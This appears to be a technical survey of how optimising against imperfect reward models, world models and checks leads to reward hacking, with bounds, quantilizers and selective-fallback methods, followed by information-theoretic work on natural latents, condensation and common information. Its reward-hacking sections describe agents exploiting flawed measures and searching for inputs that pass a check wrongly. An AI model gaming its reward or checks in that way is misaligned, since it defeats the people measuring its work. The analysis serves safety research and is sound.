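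The second part follows because selection makes no answer more than N times as likely, so it raises the mean squared error by at most a factor of N and the root-mean-square error by at most √N. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss grows at about this rate. Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case loss shrinks only like ε^(2/3), whereas a better method could achieve ε. In their tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

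*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "hacking threshold" for the point where quality stops rising and starts falling. There may be no such point, since quality may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### Average prediction error and real success

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) applies this distinction to world models, learned models that predict the effects of an agent's actions. In the paper, a planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. If g is the largest gap between predicted and true cost over all candidate plans, the chosen plan's true cost is at most 2g higher than that of the best candidate.

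The bound follows from three inequalities. The chosen plan's true cost is at most its predicted cost plus g. Its predicted cost is no higher than the best plan's, which is at most the best plan's true cost plus g. The chosen plan's true cost is therefore at most 2g above the best plan's. The bound is tight. If g is 1 and plans with true costs of 0 and 2 both have a predicted cost of 1, the planner may choose the worse one, whose true cost is 2g higher.

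The abstract describes g as the gap at the plan that the planner commits to, but the theorem requires the largest gap over all candidates. Suppose one plan has a true cost of 0 and a predicted cost of 10, and another has a true and predicted cost of 5. The planner picks the second plan, which costs 5 more than the first, even though its predicted cost was exactly right. This example also contradicts the paper's statement that only underestimates of cost matter, because overestimating the cost of the best plan can be just as harmful, as the paper's inequality allows.

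You et al. then prove that average prediction error cannot bound the loss. Engineers measure this error on recorded data, but a planner considers actions that lead to states outside the data. A model can be perfect on every recorded state and arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. They also state that the correlation between average error and success tends to zero, but this doesn't follow from the argument, so it has to be supported by experiments.

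The experiments used models trained on two simulated tasks, moving between rooms and pushing an object into place. The planner sampled 300 action sequences at a time, kept the best 50, and sampled again near those. Three models for the pushing task differed only in their random seeds. Their prediction errors were similar, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78 to 92 per cent. Across all runs, prediction error had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success, while accuracy on the states that the planner could reach had a rank correlation of 0.62. Within a single training run, the version with the lowest prediction error succeeded 90 per cent of the time, but an earlier version succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

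With only three seeds for each combination of task and training method, these correlations are very uncertain. You and colleagues also report that choosing models by their accuracy on reachable states worked no better than choosing them by measured success. In a separate test on artificial systems, a more detailed version of their bound always held but was loose, allowing losses of 20.5 and 564 when the actual losses were 0.61 and 11.9. I think the experiments are good evidence that average error can fail to predict success, but weaker evidence about what to measure instead.

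When a planner picks a plan that the model overrates, the model may not be the cause. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts this as a search error if another planner with the same model and budget could have avoided it. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) separates the causes by carrying out 128 candidate plans from the same starting point. If a planner given all the true outcomes would have picked a good plan, the error was in the prediction. Otherwise, it was in how the planner measures success.

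### Learned rewards

The same mismatch arises when an agent learns a reward function instead of a model of the world. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently low average error in the learned reward function guarantees low regret, meaning that the resulting policy earns nearly as much true reward as the best one. But how low the error must be depends on the data distribution. For any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward function to have that error and still lead to a policy with high regret.

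Both results can hold because an average error of ε limits the error in a situation only to ε/q, where q is that situation's share of the data. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.01 for a situation that makes up a tenth of the data. For one that makes up a two-thousandth, the limit is 2, which is no constraint, because rewards between 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1. Optimisation can then produce an agent that often enters the rare situation. Fluri and colleagues found that the problem can persist even when training penalises the agent for moving away from a reference policy, as is common when companies train language models on human feedback.

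*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that regret falls faster as the reward model's average error shrinks if people's preferences are clear-cut, because small errors matter most when options are nearly tied. However, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a language model can improve much more slowly with a more accurate reward model if that reward model gives nearly the same reward to all of the language model's initial answers.

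### Bounding the worst case

A limit on the worst error protects the agent however hard it searches. If predicted and true costs differ by at most g on every plan, the agent loses at most 2g. Deficiency gives this kind of protection because it covers every state of the world and every decision with losses in a fixed range.

Such a limit is hard to establish because random testing can show only that flaws are rare. Being 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 plan in 10,000 is flawed requires about 30,000 tests without a single flaw. If the agent picks from 1,000 plans, being equally confident that its chance of choosing a flawed one is below 1 per cent requires about 300,000 such tests, and this figure grows in proportion to the number of plans.

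Zhu and colleagues calculate how much data would be enough to certify every comparison between policies at once, in a world with a limited number of states. With 100 states, three actions and plans of ten steps, their formula requires about 1.6 million samples for each of the 300 combinations of state and action. At 95 per cent confidence, this certifies only improvements that exceed the model's error allowance by at least 0.9, out of a largest possible total of 10. Fewer samples may be enough, but they also prove that the number needed must grow with the inverse square of the improvement to be detected.

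### Limiting the search

The alternative is to optimise less. A quantilizer picks a plan at random from, say, the top 1 per cent by score, instead of taking the highest-scoring plan. This makes any plan at most 100 times as likely as if the agent had picked at random from all plans, no matter how many it considers. If 1 plan in 10,000 is flawed, the agent therefore picks a flawed plan with a probability of at most 0.01.

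*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. It also asks how to estimate the expected harm of a random pick and how to decide how much risk to accept. Another difficulty is that the limit applies to each choice, so an agent that makes 1,000 separate choices, each with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, will almost certainly make a flawed one.

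*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect quantilizers to be worth their drawbacks, because they restrict all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts. More selective methods may have smaller drawbacks. Huang and colleagues propose a rule that never selects answers scoring below a threshold and makes the others more likely in proportion to how far they exceed it. The rule can multiply any answer's probability only up to a limit that doesn't depend on the sample size N, so its guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

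The loss under this rule is at most √C × ε, up to a constant factor, where C measures how rare good answers are. If good answers make up 1 per cent of what the language model writes, C is 100, and an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of around 0.1. No method can guarantee a better rate from this information. But the ideal threshold depends on C and ε, which the developer may not know. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises this approach as too conservative in practice because it can also reject better answers that are slightly unusual. It proposes a different form of pessimism about unfamiliar answers, and reports that quality then keeps improving as N grows.

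### Checking where the planner goes

Developers can also collect data on the plans that the agent favours. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) fit a model over repeated rounds and prove that this yields a nearly optimal policy even if no available model is exactly right. They assume that some model can reach a low training error and that the agent has access to a good exploration distribution (a varied set of situations to learn from). They demonstrate the method on helicopter control.

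*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does something similar for rewards. People compare the behaviour of a trusted reference policy with that of a policy optimised for the current reward function, and their feedback corrects the function where optimisation has exploited it. Total regret over all rounds has a known upper bound under certain conditions, including that either policy could still be the best one given the data so far.

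Zhu and colleagues propose a method in which the agent acts on its world model only if the predicted gain over a fallback policy is larger than a bound on the relevant error. Otherwise it keeps to the fallback and gathers evidence about the model. They tested the method on three benchmarks in which language models have to call software tools correctly.

| Average success rate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
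|---|---|---|
| No world model | 63.5% | 74.0% |
| Always follow the world model | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| Follow it only when the gain exceeds the error bound | 91.6% | 92.0% |

Following the world model blindly was worse than not having one, and following it selectively was much better than either. However, the simplest version of the error bound is based on past requests and holds for new requests of the same kind. An agent that searches thousands of possible requests for one that passes the check can find the rare cases where the bound is wrong, just as it finds flawed plans.

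A check also covers only the search that the developers ran. *Embedded Agency* points out that the most dangerous failures, in which something inside the search space exploits the measure of success, tend to appear only once optimisation is powerful. In the earlier example, a developer who tests an agent that compares 10 plans will see a flawed choice in about one of every 1,000 trials. If users then let the agent compare 10,000 plans, it will make a flawed choice in more than half of trials.

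## When can one mind's concept be translated into another's?

In the cases so far, whoever used an abstraction knew what it was an abstraction of, but this no longer holds when two minds model the same world and neither knows how the other's model works. In an example from *A visual guide to natural latents*, Alice sorts the plants in a field into tulips and sunflowers. Bob sorts them into "snarks" and "boojums", using slightly different limits on height and colour. Both predict the field well, and "snark" means roughly "tulip".

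Two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal variables, so good predictions alone don't guarantee that one model's concepts can be translated into the other's. Wentworth and Lorell trace this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They ask what conditions Alice's concept must meet for her to be certain that it is a function of Bob's, without knowing which concept Bob uses.

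The setup has two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as a plant's height and its colour. Alice and Bob agree on the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂, and on how the data is divided between them. Each then explains the observations with a latent variable, Λ for Bob and Λ′ for Alice.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ. In a field of sunflowers and tulips, height helps to predict colour, because the sunflowers are tall and yellow while the tulips are short and red. Within each species, height doesn't help to predict colour, so species mediates between them. The mediation error is I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the number of bits that one observation provides about the other once Λ is known.

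A latent is redundant if each observation alone fixes its value. Any small patch of a photograph of a red bicycle's frame shows that the bicycle is red. The redundancy errors are H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂), the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing just one observation. (A weaker version, in which the latent may also contain randomness of its own, comes up later.)

Mediation sets a minimum on what a latent contains, and redundancy sets a maximum. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, the observations are two distant chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Temperature and pressure together mediate between the chunks, and they still do if we add the result of an unrelated die roll. Whether the gas is hotter than 50°C is redundant, because either chunk alone reveals the answer, but that answer leaves out much of the information the chunks share.

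A natural latent meets both conditions. Temperature and pressure are natural latents to a very good approximation. The bias of a die is one to reasonable precision if each observation is a batch of 1,000 rolls. If a system changes quickly in most respects but keeps one property almost unchanged, that property is an approximate natural latent between the system's current state and its state much later.

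### The central theorem

The theorem says that a mediator determines any redundant latent. With errors included, it reads

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

If all three errors are zero, Bob's latent determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell compare the mediator Λ to a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Anything that both observations reveal must have passed through the pipe, so it must also be in Λ.

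The proof needs only the chain rule for information. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁).

The last term is at most H(Λ′|X₁), because knowing Λ as well can't increase the average uncertainty. For the other term, note that X₁ provides at least as much information about Λ′ and X₂ together as it does about Λ′ alone. The chain rule splits that larger amount in two:

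I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂).

The final term is information about Λ′ given X₂, so it can't exceed H(Λ′|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once X₂ is known. Adding the pieces gives the theorem.

Each error on the right-hand side involves only one agent's latent, so Alice can calculate her two errors from her own model, and Bob can calculate his from his own. The bound holds for any relationship between the two latents that is consistent with both models. It requires the two models to give the observations the same distribution, and small disagreements can cause serious problems, as a later section explains.

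The theorem requires Alice's concept to be redundant, while Bob's only has to mediate and may contain much other information. For example, if Bob is an AI system that tracks every molecule in one chunk of the gas, his latent still determines the temperature.

Three properties of natural latents follow, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* calls minimality, maximality and uniqueness. Minimality means that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. Maximality means that it is the largest redundant latent, because it determines all the others. Uniqueness means that if Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's latent determines the other's. In the approximate case, the uncertainty about either latent given the other is at most the mediation error plus two redundancy errors.

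### A small error can still hide a whole concept

The bound is tight. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent alarms, each of which sounds on one occasion in 1,000. Alice's concept is the complete record of which alarms are sounding, and Bob's is a constant. Because the alarms are independent, Bob's constant mediates perfectly. Each alarm has an entropy of 0.0114 bits, so knowing the state of one leaves 0.0114 bits of uncertainty about Alice's record. Bob has 0.0228 bits of uncertainty about the record, which is the maximum the theorem allows.

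Alice's record also mediates perfectly, so by the definitions it is a natural latent to within 0.0114 bits, and so is Bob's constant. According to the uniqueness result, the two are equivalent to within 0.0228 bits, yet Alice's record tracks alarms and Bob's constant contains no information. The 0.0228 bits equal the entire entropy of Alice's concept. An error in bits is therefore meaningful only relative to the entropy of the concept, which may be very small if the concept concerns rare events.

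### Why redundancy is necessary

Alice wants a guarantee that her concept is a function of Bob's to within ε bits, whatever mediator he uses. Bob could use X₁ itself, which always mediates perfectly because X₂ can't reveal anything more about X₁ to someone who already knows it. Alice's concept must therefore be a function of X₁ to within ε bits and, by the same argument, of X₂. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, so only concepts that satisfy it can have the guarantee.

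A guarantee of ε therefore requires redundancy to within ε, but the theorem gives only a guarantee of 2ε from that redundancy, even when Bob's mediation is exact. The alarms example shows that this factor of two can actually occur.

Wentworth and Lorell separately assume that Alice's latent mediates. Without that assumption, a constant would pass the test. Any latent determines a constant, so translation would be guaranteed, but only trivially, since a constant carries no information.

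A concept may still translate well without the guarantee. For example, suppose two instruments each misread the fair bit from earlier sections 10 per cent of the time. The bit mediates between the readings, but each reading leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it, so it is far from redundant. The translation is perfect if Bob's latent is also the bit, but if his latent is a copy of the first reading, the best translation is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Alice would have to examine Bob's model to know which case applies, which the guarantee was meant to make unnecessary.

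The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the translation. Suppose Bob stores X₁ in encrypted form, with each code standing for exactly one value of X₁. The code mediates just as well as X₁ does, and Alice's concept is still a function of it, but computing that function without the key might take longer than the age of the universe. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a milder version of this problem, which is that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

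They also apply the theorem to scientific theories. If a physicist's concept is a natural latent between two parts of the world, any later theory that predicts those parts equally well and explains everything they have in common must contain the old concept in some form. The physicist can check whether the concept is a natural latent before anyone has thought of the later theory.

### Carol's coin

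In the coin example from the opening section, the observations are two batches of 1,000 coin flips by Carol. Λ is the coin's bias, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Λ′ is the median of the first batch, meaning the side that came up more often.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own median, so that redundancy error is also zero. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Wentworth and Lorell check that figure with a rough estimate. A batch of 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6 per cent of the time and leaves roughly 1 bit of uncertainty when it does, for an average of 0.06 bits.

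Their stated bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, for a total of about 0.12 bits. They leave improving it as an exercise. The form of the theorem given above has a separate term for each redundancy error, so the bound is 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits, half as much. The true uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

We can convert these numbers into a bound on the chance of guessing the median wrongly. As with the learned features earlier, the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the remaining entropy in bits.

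| | Uncertainty about the median (bits) | Chance of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Bound that counts the larger error twice | 0.12 | at most 5.8% |
| Bound with separate errors | 0.058 | at most 2.9% |
| Actual value | 0.041 | 1.3% |

This conversion resolves a question that *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open in a footnote, which is whether low conditional entropy implies that some function of one variable equals the other with high probability. It does, because the function can return the other variable's most likely value given the first.

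For a concept with many possible values, a small error in bits is a much stricter condition than a small chance of being wrong. Suppose a latent is a string of 1,000 random bits, and an observation shows the whole string except on one occasion in 1,000, when it is blank. An observer can identify the latent correctly at least 99.9 per cent of the time. But a blank leaves 1,000 bits of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty over all observations is 1 bit.

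Carol's 1.3 per cent is also an average over coins. For an exactly fair coin, using the bias to guess which side came up more often is no better than chance. Translation between the two concepts works well unless someone selects the coins for which it fails.

### Rules for combining approximate diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams instead of entropies, which is convenient for systems with many variables. In each diagram, a variable depends on earlier ones only through those with arrows into it. For instance, the diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂ expresses mediation. A diagram's error is the KL divergence of the true distribution from the one the diagram describes, which is built from the true conditional probabilities.

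A diagram can contain the same variable twice. The diagram Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′ means that Λ mediates between Λ′ and itself. A variable is independent of itself only if its value is fixed, so the diagram holds exactly only if Λ determines Λ′. The error is H(Λ′|Λ).

The "Frankenstein rule" allows a new diagram to be built from parts of others, provided that a single ordering of the variables fits them all. For example, the variables might be rain, wet roads, accidents and sirens, in that order. If accidents depend on rain only through wet roads, to within 0.01 bits, and sirens depend on rain and wet roads only through accidents, to within 0.02 bits, then the chain from rain to wet roads to accidents to sirens holds to within 0.03 bits. The rule works because KL divergence splits into one term for each variable, and every term for the new diagram comes from one of the original diagrams.

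Under the "bookkeeping rule", if every distribution that satisfies one diagram exactly also satisfies a second, then the second diagram is weaker and its error is no larger than the first's. For example, adding an arrow weakens a diagram, so it can't increase the error.

By the "Dangly Bit Lemma", if X determines Y to within ε bits, attaching a copy of Y to X in any diagram raises the diagram's error by at most ε.

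The proof of the theorem now takes three steps. We start with X₁ ← Λ → X₂, attach one copy of Λ′ to X₁ and another to X₂, and then ignore X₁ and X₂. This leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, whose error is at most the sum of the mediation error and the two redundancy errors.

These errors add because each one compares a diagram with the same true distribution. KL divergence along a chain of simplified models, by contrast, can explode, as an earlier section showed. Another rule, "factorization transfer", involves a second distribution. If Q satisfies a diagram exactly and the KL divergence of P from Q is at most ε, then P satisfies the diagram to within ε. Because Q must satisfy the diagram exactly, the rule can't be applied repeatedly along a chain of approximations.

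### Many observations

Most concepts concern more than two observations, and the bound can get much worse as the number of observations grows. Suppose Alice's concept is whether a coin favours heads, and the observations are 2,000 flips. As before, the coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A single flip leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about this one-bit concept, so treating each flip as an observation gives a useless bound.

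An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper used a weaker form of redundancy, in which dropping any one observation loses no information about the latent. With the remaining 1,999 flips, the uncertainty is only 0.029 bits. But the proof then has to go through the flips one at a time. For a mediator with no error, H(Λ′|Λ) is the sum of what each successive flip would reveal about Λ′, plus whatever uncertainty remains after all of them. By the same argument as before, each of these 2,001 amounts is at most 0.029 bits, so the bound on their total is 58 bits.

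Their remedy is to group the flips into two halves and treat each half as one observation. Each half leaves an error of 0.041 bits, and the bound contains only two such errors.

| Requirement | Uncertainty left (bits) | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each flip fixes the concept | 0.811 | 1.62 |
| Any 1,999 flips fix the concept | 0.029 | 58 |
| Each half fixes the concept | 0.041 | 0.082 |

Grouping the flips into halves can't increase either kind of error compared with using single flips. Each half reveals at least as much about the concept as any single flip in it, and dependence between flips in the same half no longer adds to the mediator's error.

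Grouping the flips into halves also extends the guarantee to more minds. If Bob's latent is a copy of the first 1,000 flips, it mediates between the halves but not among all the individual flips, because it leaves some doubt about the bias that the later flips share.

The 58-bit figure is high partly because it counts all the remaining uncertainty again for every flip, although one more flip would remove only about 0.000007 bits of it. If Alice's and Bob's latents are related only through the observations, as the earlier version of the paper assumed, we can count just that small amount for each flip. This reduces the bound to 0.044 bits, which is lower than the bound from grouping.

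### Condensation

Natural latents describe one shared concept at a time, while Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation describes a whole system of them. *Condensation and relevance* explains that condensation, like natural latents, is meant to derive agreement on concepts from agreement on a few given variables.

*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) presents its theory as a way of organising notebooks. A clerk at an information desk gets one or more questions at once and must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimise the amount of text in those notebooks. If two questions depend on the same background, it is best to put that background in a separate notebook with both tags, so that the clerk never carries it twice. The notebooks are the latent variables, and the questions are the given variables.

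*Elementary condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two options from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Any two words contain 3 bits of information: one for the topic and one for each choice. Someone who stores the three words separately has to read 4 bits to recover two of them, because the topic is stored with each word. Storing the topic once, with a tag for all three words, reduces this to 3 bits.

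A condensation's score on a set of questions is the sum of the entropies of the relevant latents, each conditional on the latents with a wider scope (those relevant to the same questions and more). This score can't be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if its score equals that entropy for every set of questions, and the excess measures how far it falls short.

For two observations, this excess comes from the same mediation and redundancy errors as before. With Λ as the shared latent and X₁ and X₂ stored as private ones, retrieving X₁ takes H(Λ) + H(X₁|Λ) bits, which exceeds the entropy of X₁ by exactly H(Λ|X₁), one of the redundancy errors. Retrieving both takes H(Λ) + H(X₁|Λ) + H(X₂|Λ) bits. This exceeds their joint entropy by the mediation error, I(X₁;X₂|Λ), plus H(Λ|X₁,X₂), which is no larger than either redundancy error. A good natural latent therefore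 gives a good condensation.

With more variables, a good condensation may not exist, and Demski notes that sometimes even an approximate one is impossible. Suppose two of the given variables are independent fair bits and a third shows whether they differ. Any two of them determine the third, so each pair has information about it that neither member has alone. Adding up the bits needed for each set of questions shows that under any arrangement of the latents, at least one set takes a quarter of a bit more than necessary to answer.

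If two people each have a perfect condensation of the same variables, their concepts match cumulatively. For any scope, the latents with that scope or a wider one in one person's condensation determine the corresponding latents in the other's, and vice versa. If the condensations have errors, information can leak from one latent into its neighbours, and matching becomes harder.

Eisenstat's survey of open problems, *Research directions in condensation* (2026), therefore proposes "almost perfect condensation", which has three requirements. There must not be too many latents. Any set of observations that overlaps enough with a latent's scope must nearly determine that latent. Groups of latents must be nearly independent given the latents they share. To isolate one concept, the proof removes unwanted latents one at a time, and each removal can add a small error, so the total error can grow with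 the number of latents, much as the earlier bound grew with the number of flips.

How closely two such systems match depends on how much the scopes of the latents differ within each system. If they differ enough in both systems, the latents match one to one. If they differ enough in only one system, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other. If they differ enough in neither, each latent is still well approximated by a function of a small set of latents in the other system.

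Eisenstat illustrates the last case with a random walk. One person records the walk's position at a central time, then at times within each half, and so on. Another person does the same with different times. No record in one system equals any record in the other, but a few of the second person's more detailed records nearly determine each of the first person's broader ones, so a translation exists, though not word for word. Visual scenes cause similar difficulty because the concepts of a tree and one of its branches overlap too much to separate cleanly.

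Eisenstat says that theorems of this kind can be proved but does not fully state or prove them. The main worked example has several dice of unknown bias, and each observation combines rolls of different dice. Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples.

There is less evidence from real networks. *Elementary condensation* scored features from a small language model and from GPT-2 small (2019). It extracted the features with sparse autoencoders, which describe each input with a few active features out of many, and with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. On artificial data with seven known concepts, the autoencoder's features got 86 per cent of the way to the ideal score. They also scored better than principal components on the openings of children's stories. But when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier, principal components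 scored better. The autoencoder had split this concept into many features, such as "the word is gym" and "the word is pen".

The experiment compared methods by their scores. It did not test condensation's prediction that two representations that score well contain the same concepts.

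## Why is exact redundancy rare, and what does the approximate kind cost?

Alice's guarantee of translation requires a concept that can be determined from any single observation. In the 1970s, information theorists worked out when such concepts exist while trying to define what two correlated data sources have in common.

### Three measures of what two observers share

Suppose a machine has one of four equally likely faults. Alice's display doesn't distinguish fault 1 from fault 4, and Bob's doesn't distinguish fault 1 from fault 2. If fault 2 occurs, Alice and Bob both know that the fault is 1 or 2. But Bob can't rule out fault 1, and if the fault were 1, Alice couldn't rule out fault 4. The only question that both can always answer is whether the machine has fault 3. This example is adapted from Banerjee and Griffith's *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015), which connects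 it to common knowledge in game theory.

Gács–Körner common information, the strict measure from the opening section, counts only what both observers can compute with certainty. Here, both can compute only whether the fault is fault 3, and the answer has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The mutual information between the displays is 1 bit, so 0.189 bits of what they share statistically don't correspond to anything both observers can determine with certainty.

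We can find the shared variable in general by drawing a dot for each observation Alice or Bob might make, and joining two dots with a line if Alice and Bob can make those observations together. A variable that both can compute with certainty must have the same value at both ends of every line, so it is constant within each connected group of dots. The most informative such variable has a different value for each group.

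Aaron Wyner approached the problem from the other side in 1975. Wyner's common information is the least information about the observations that a latent can contain if it explains their entire correlation:

min I(Λ; X₁,X₂), over all Λ that make X₁ and X₂ independent.

*Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation* (Tan, 2021) restates Wyner's practical interpretation of common information. Two machines that can't communicate must imitate X₁ and X₂ with the right correlation. Wyner's common information is the smallest number of shared random bits they need per pair when they generate many pairs.

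The mutual information between X₁ and X₂ is at least the entropy of any variable that can be computed from either one alone, because each observation fully determines that variable. It is at most the information contained in a latent that explains their whole correlation, because everything the observations share passes through that latent.

An exact natural latent exists only if the Gács–Körner common information, the mutual information and Wyner's common information are all equal. Each observation determines the latent, so the latent's entropy is at most the Gács–Körner information. The observations are independent given the latent, so its entropy is also at least Wyner's. Since the Gács–Körner information never exceeds the mutual information, which never exceeds Wyner's, all three must be equal. Conversely, if the Gács–Körner information equals the mutual information, the observations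 are independent given the Gács–Körner shared variable, so that variable is an exact natural latent.

Ahlswede and Körner (2006) proved in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript from 1974, that Wyner's common information equals the mutual information exactly when the Gács–Körner common information does, so it is enough to check either gap. They also objected to Wyner calling his quantity "common information", arguing that what two sources have in common shouldn't exceed their mutual information. For natural latents, the Gács–Körner and Wyner definitions are the redundancy and mediation conditions, respectively, each taken to its limit.

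### One per cent of noise

Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy of it, except that an independent fair bit sometimes replaces the copy. The replacement matches X₁ half the time, so replacing the copy 20 per cent of the time makes X₂ differ from X₁ 10 per cent of the time.

| How often an independent bit replaces the copy | Gács–Körner (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Wyner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
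| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% of the time | 0 | 0.955 | 0.995 |
| 10% of the time | 0 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| 20% of the time | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

The Gács–Körner column shows the jump described in the opening section. The jump happens because any noise joins two separate groups of dots into one. Ahlswede and Körner point out that the Gács–Körner information depends only on which combinations have zero probability. Wentworth and Lorell likewise call zero probabilities "extremely load-bearing" for exact natural latents. Real measurements seldom rule out any combination completely, so exact redundancy is rare.

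Wyner's figure for the 10 per cent instrument comes from a hidden fair bit that both observers read, each making independent errors 5.3 per cent of the time, so their readings disagree 10 per cent of the time. The hidden bit explains all 0.531 bits of correlation between the readings, but a latent must carry 0.873 bits of information about the readings to do this.

The observers cannot escape this by tolerating a small chance of disagreement and collecting more data. Suppose they each record a long sequence of noisy pairs and then compute a shared string. If they write down their own bits, with the copy replaced 1 per cent of the time, the probability that 1,000 bits all match is 0.7 per cent. Gács and Körner proved in "Common information is far less than mutual information" (*Problems of Control and Information Theory*, 1973) that no scheme gives them a fixed number of shared bits per pair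 with a vanishing chance of error. The only exceptions are distributions that already split into separate groups, as *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) explains before giving a new proof of the result.

Such distributions do exist in artificial data. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on pairs of generated images that shared some features exactly. In one set, the colours of the floor, the wall and the object varied independently between the two images, and the other features matched. The network correctly separated the shared features from the rest.

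They also relaxed the definition so that the shared variable may be partly random, as long as both images give it the same probability distribution. That change alone doesn't remove the fragility, because the distribution must still be the same throughout each connected group. Their training method helps more, because it penalises small differences between the two distributions instead of forbidding them.

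Wentworth and Lorell built their theory for approximate conditions from the start. In one of their examples, the observations are two random sets of 1,000 dogs, and the latent is the general statistical properties of dogs. They acknowledge that neither set gives an exact estimate of those properties and that the sets may not be perfectly independent given them. The failure of exact redundancy therefore doesn't undermine the theory, but it leaves open how small the errors can be.

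### The sum rule

We now use the weaker version of redundancy mentioned earlier, which allows the latent to contain randomness of its own. Alice's redundancy error is I(Λ;X₂|X₁), the information Bob's observation adds about the latent beyond what Alice's provides. Bob's is I(Λ;X₁|X₂). Each is at most the corresponding strict error in the translation theorem, H(Λ|X₁) for Alice, which also counts randomness that neither observation reveals. Any lower bound on the weak errors therefore applies to the strict ones too.

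The two errors obey an exact equation for any latent and any distribution with finite information:

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ).

In words, the total redundancy error is the latent's information about the observations, minus the information they share, plus the mediation error.

The proof uses the chain rule. Bob's error is what both observations reveal about the latent, minus what his own reveals:

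I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = I(Λ;X₁,X₂) − I(Λ;X₂).

For Alice's error, consider what Λ and X₁ together reveal about X₂. Counting X₁ first gives I(X₁;X₂) + I(Λ;X₂|X₁), and counting Λ first gives I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ). These are equal, so

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ) − I(X₁;X₂).

When we add the two errors, I(Λ;X₂) cancels and leaves the sum rule.

If the mediation error is zero, the smallest possible total redundancy error is Wyner's information minus the mutual information. For the 10 per cent instrument, this is 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits for each observer. The rule also helps explain why Ahlswede and Körner had to check only one gap. If Wyner's information equals the mutual information, the best mediator has no redundancy error, so it contains no information beyond the variable that both observers can compute.

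Part of the link between these errors and Wyner's common information predates *Gaussian Natural Latents*, the introduction to a 2026 series of posts, which describes the link as apparently new. In *Assisted Common Information with an Application to Secure Two-Party Sampling*, Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran (2012) studied the same three errors under the name "tension", and one of their equations is the sum rule for a mediation error of zero. They wanted to know which correlated data two people can generate without either learning more about the other's data than their own data reveals.

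Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran point out that the three errors have to be considered together, because for any two of them, some choice of latent makes both zero. A constant latent has no redundancy error but leaves the whole correlation unexplained. If the latent is X₁, it mediates perfectly and Alice knows it exactly, so the only error is what Bob doesn't know about it.

The sum rule also simplifies the search for good latents. If we fix how much information the latent contains about the observations, the total redundancy error and the mediation error differ by a constant, so anything that lowers one lowers the other. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* reaches the same conclusion for latents without randomness of their own. It recommends fixing the latent's entropy and maximising the sum of its mutual information with each observation, which is probably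 easier to compute than the two conditions. A larger entropy gives less mediation error and more redundancy error. The trade-off lies between the entropy of the largest redundant variable and that of the smallest mediator.

### Two thermometers

No formula is known for Wyner's information for most distributions. *Gaussian Natural Latents* therefore starts with jointly Gaussian variables, whose weighted sums are all normally distributed. Their correlations determine all the errors.

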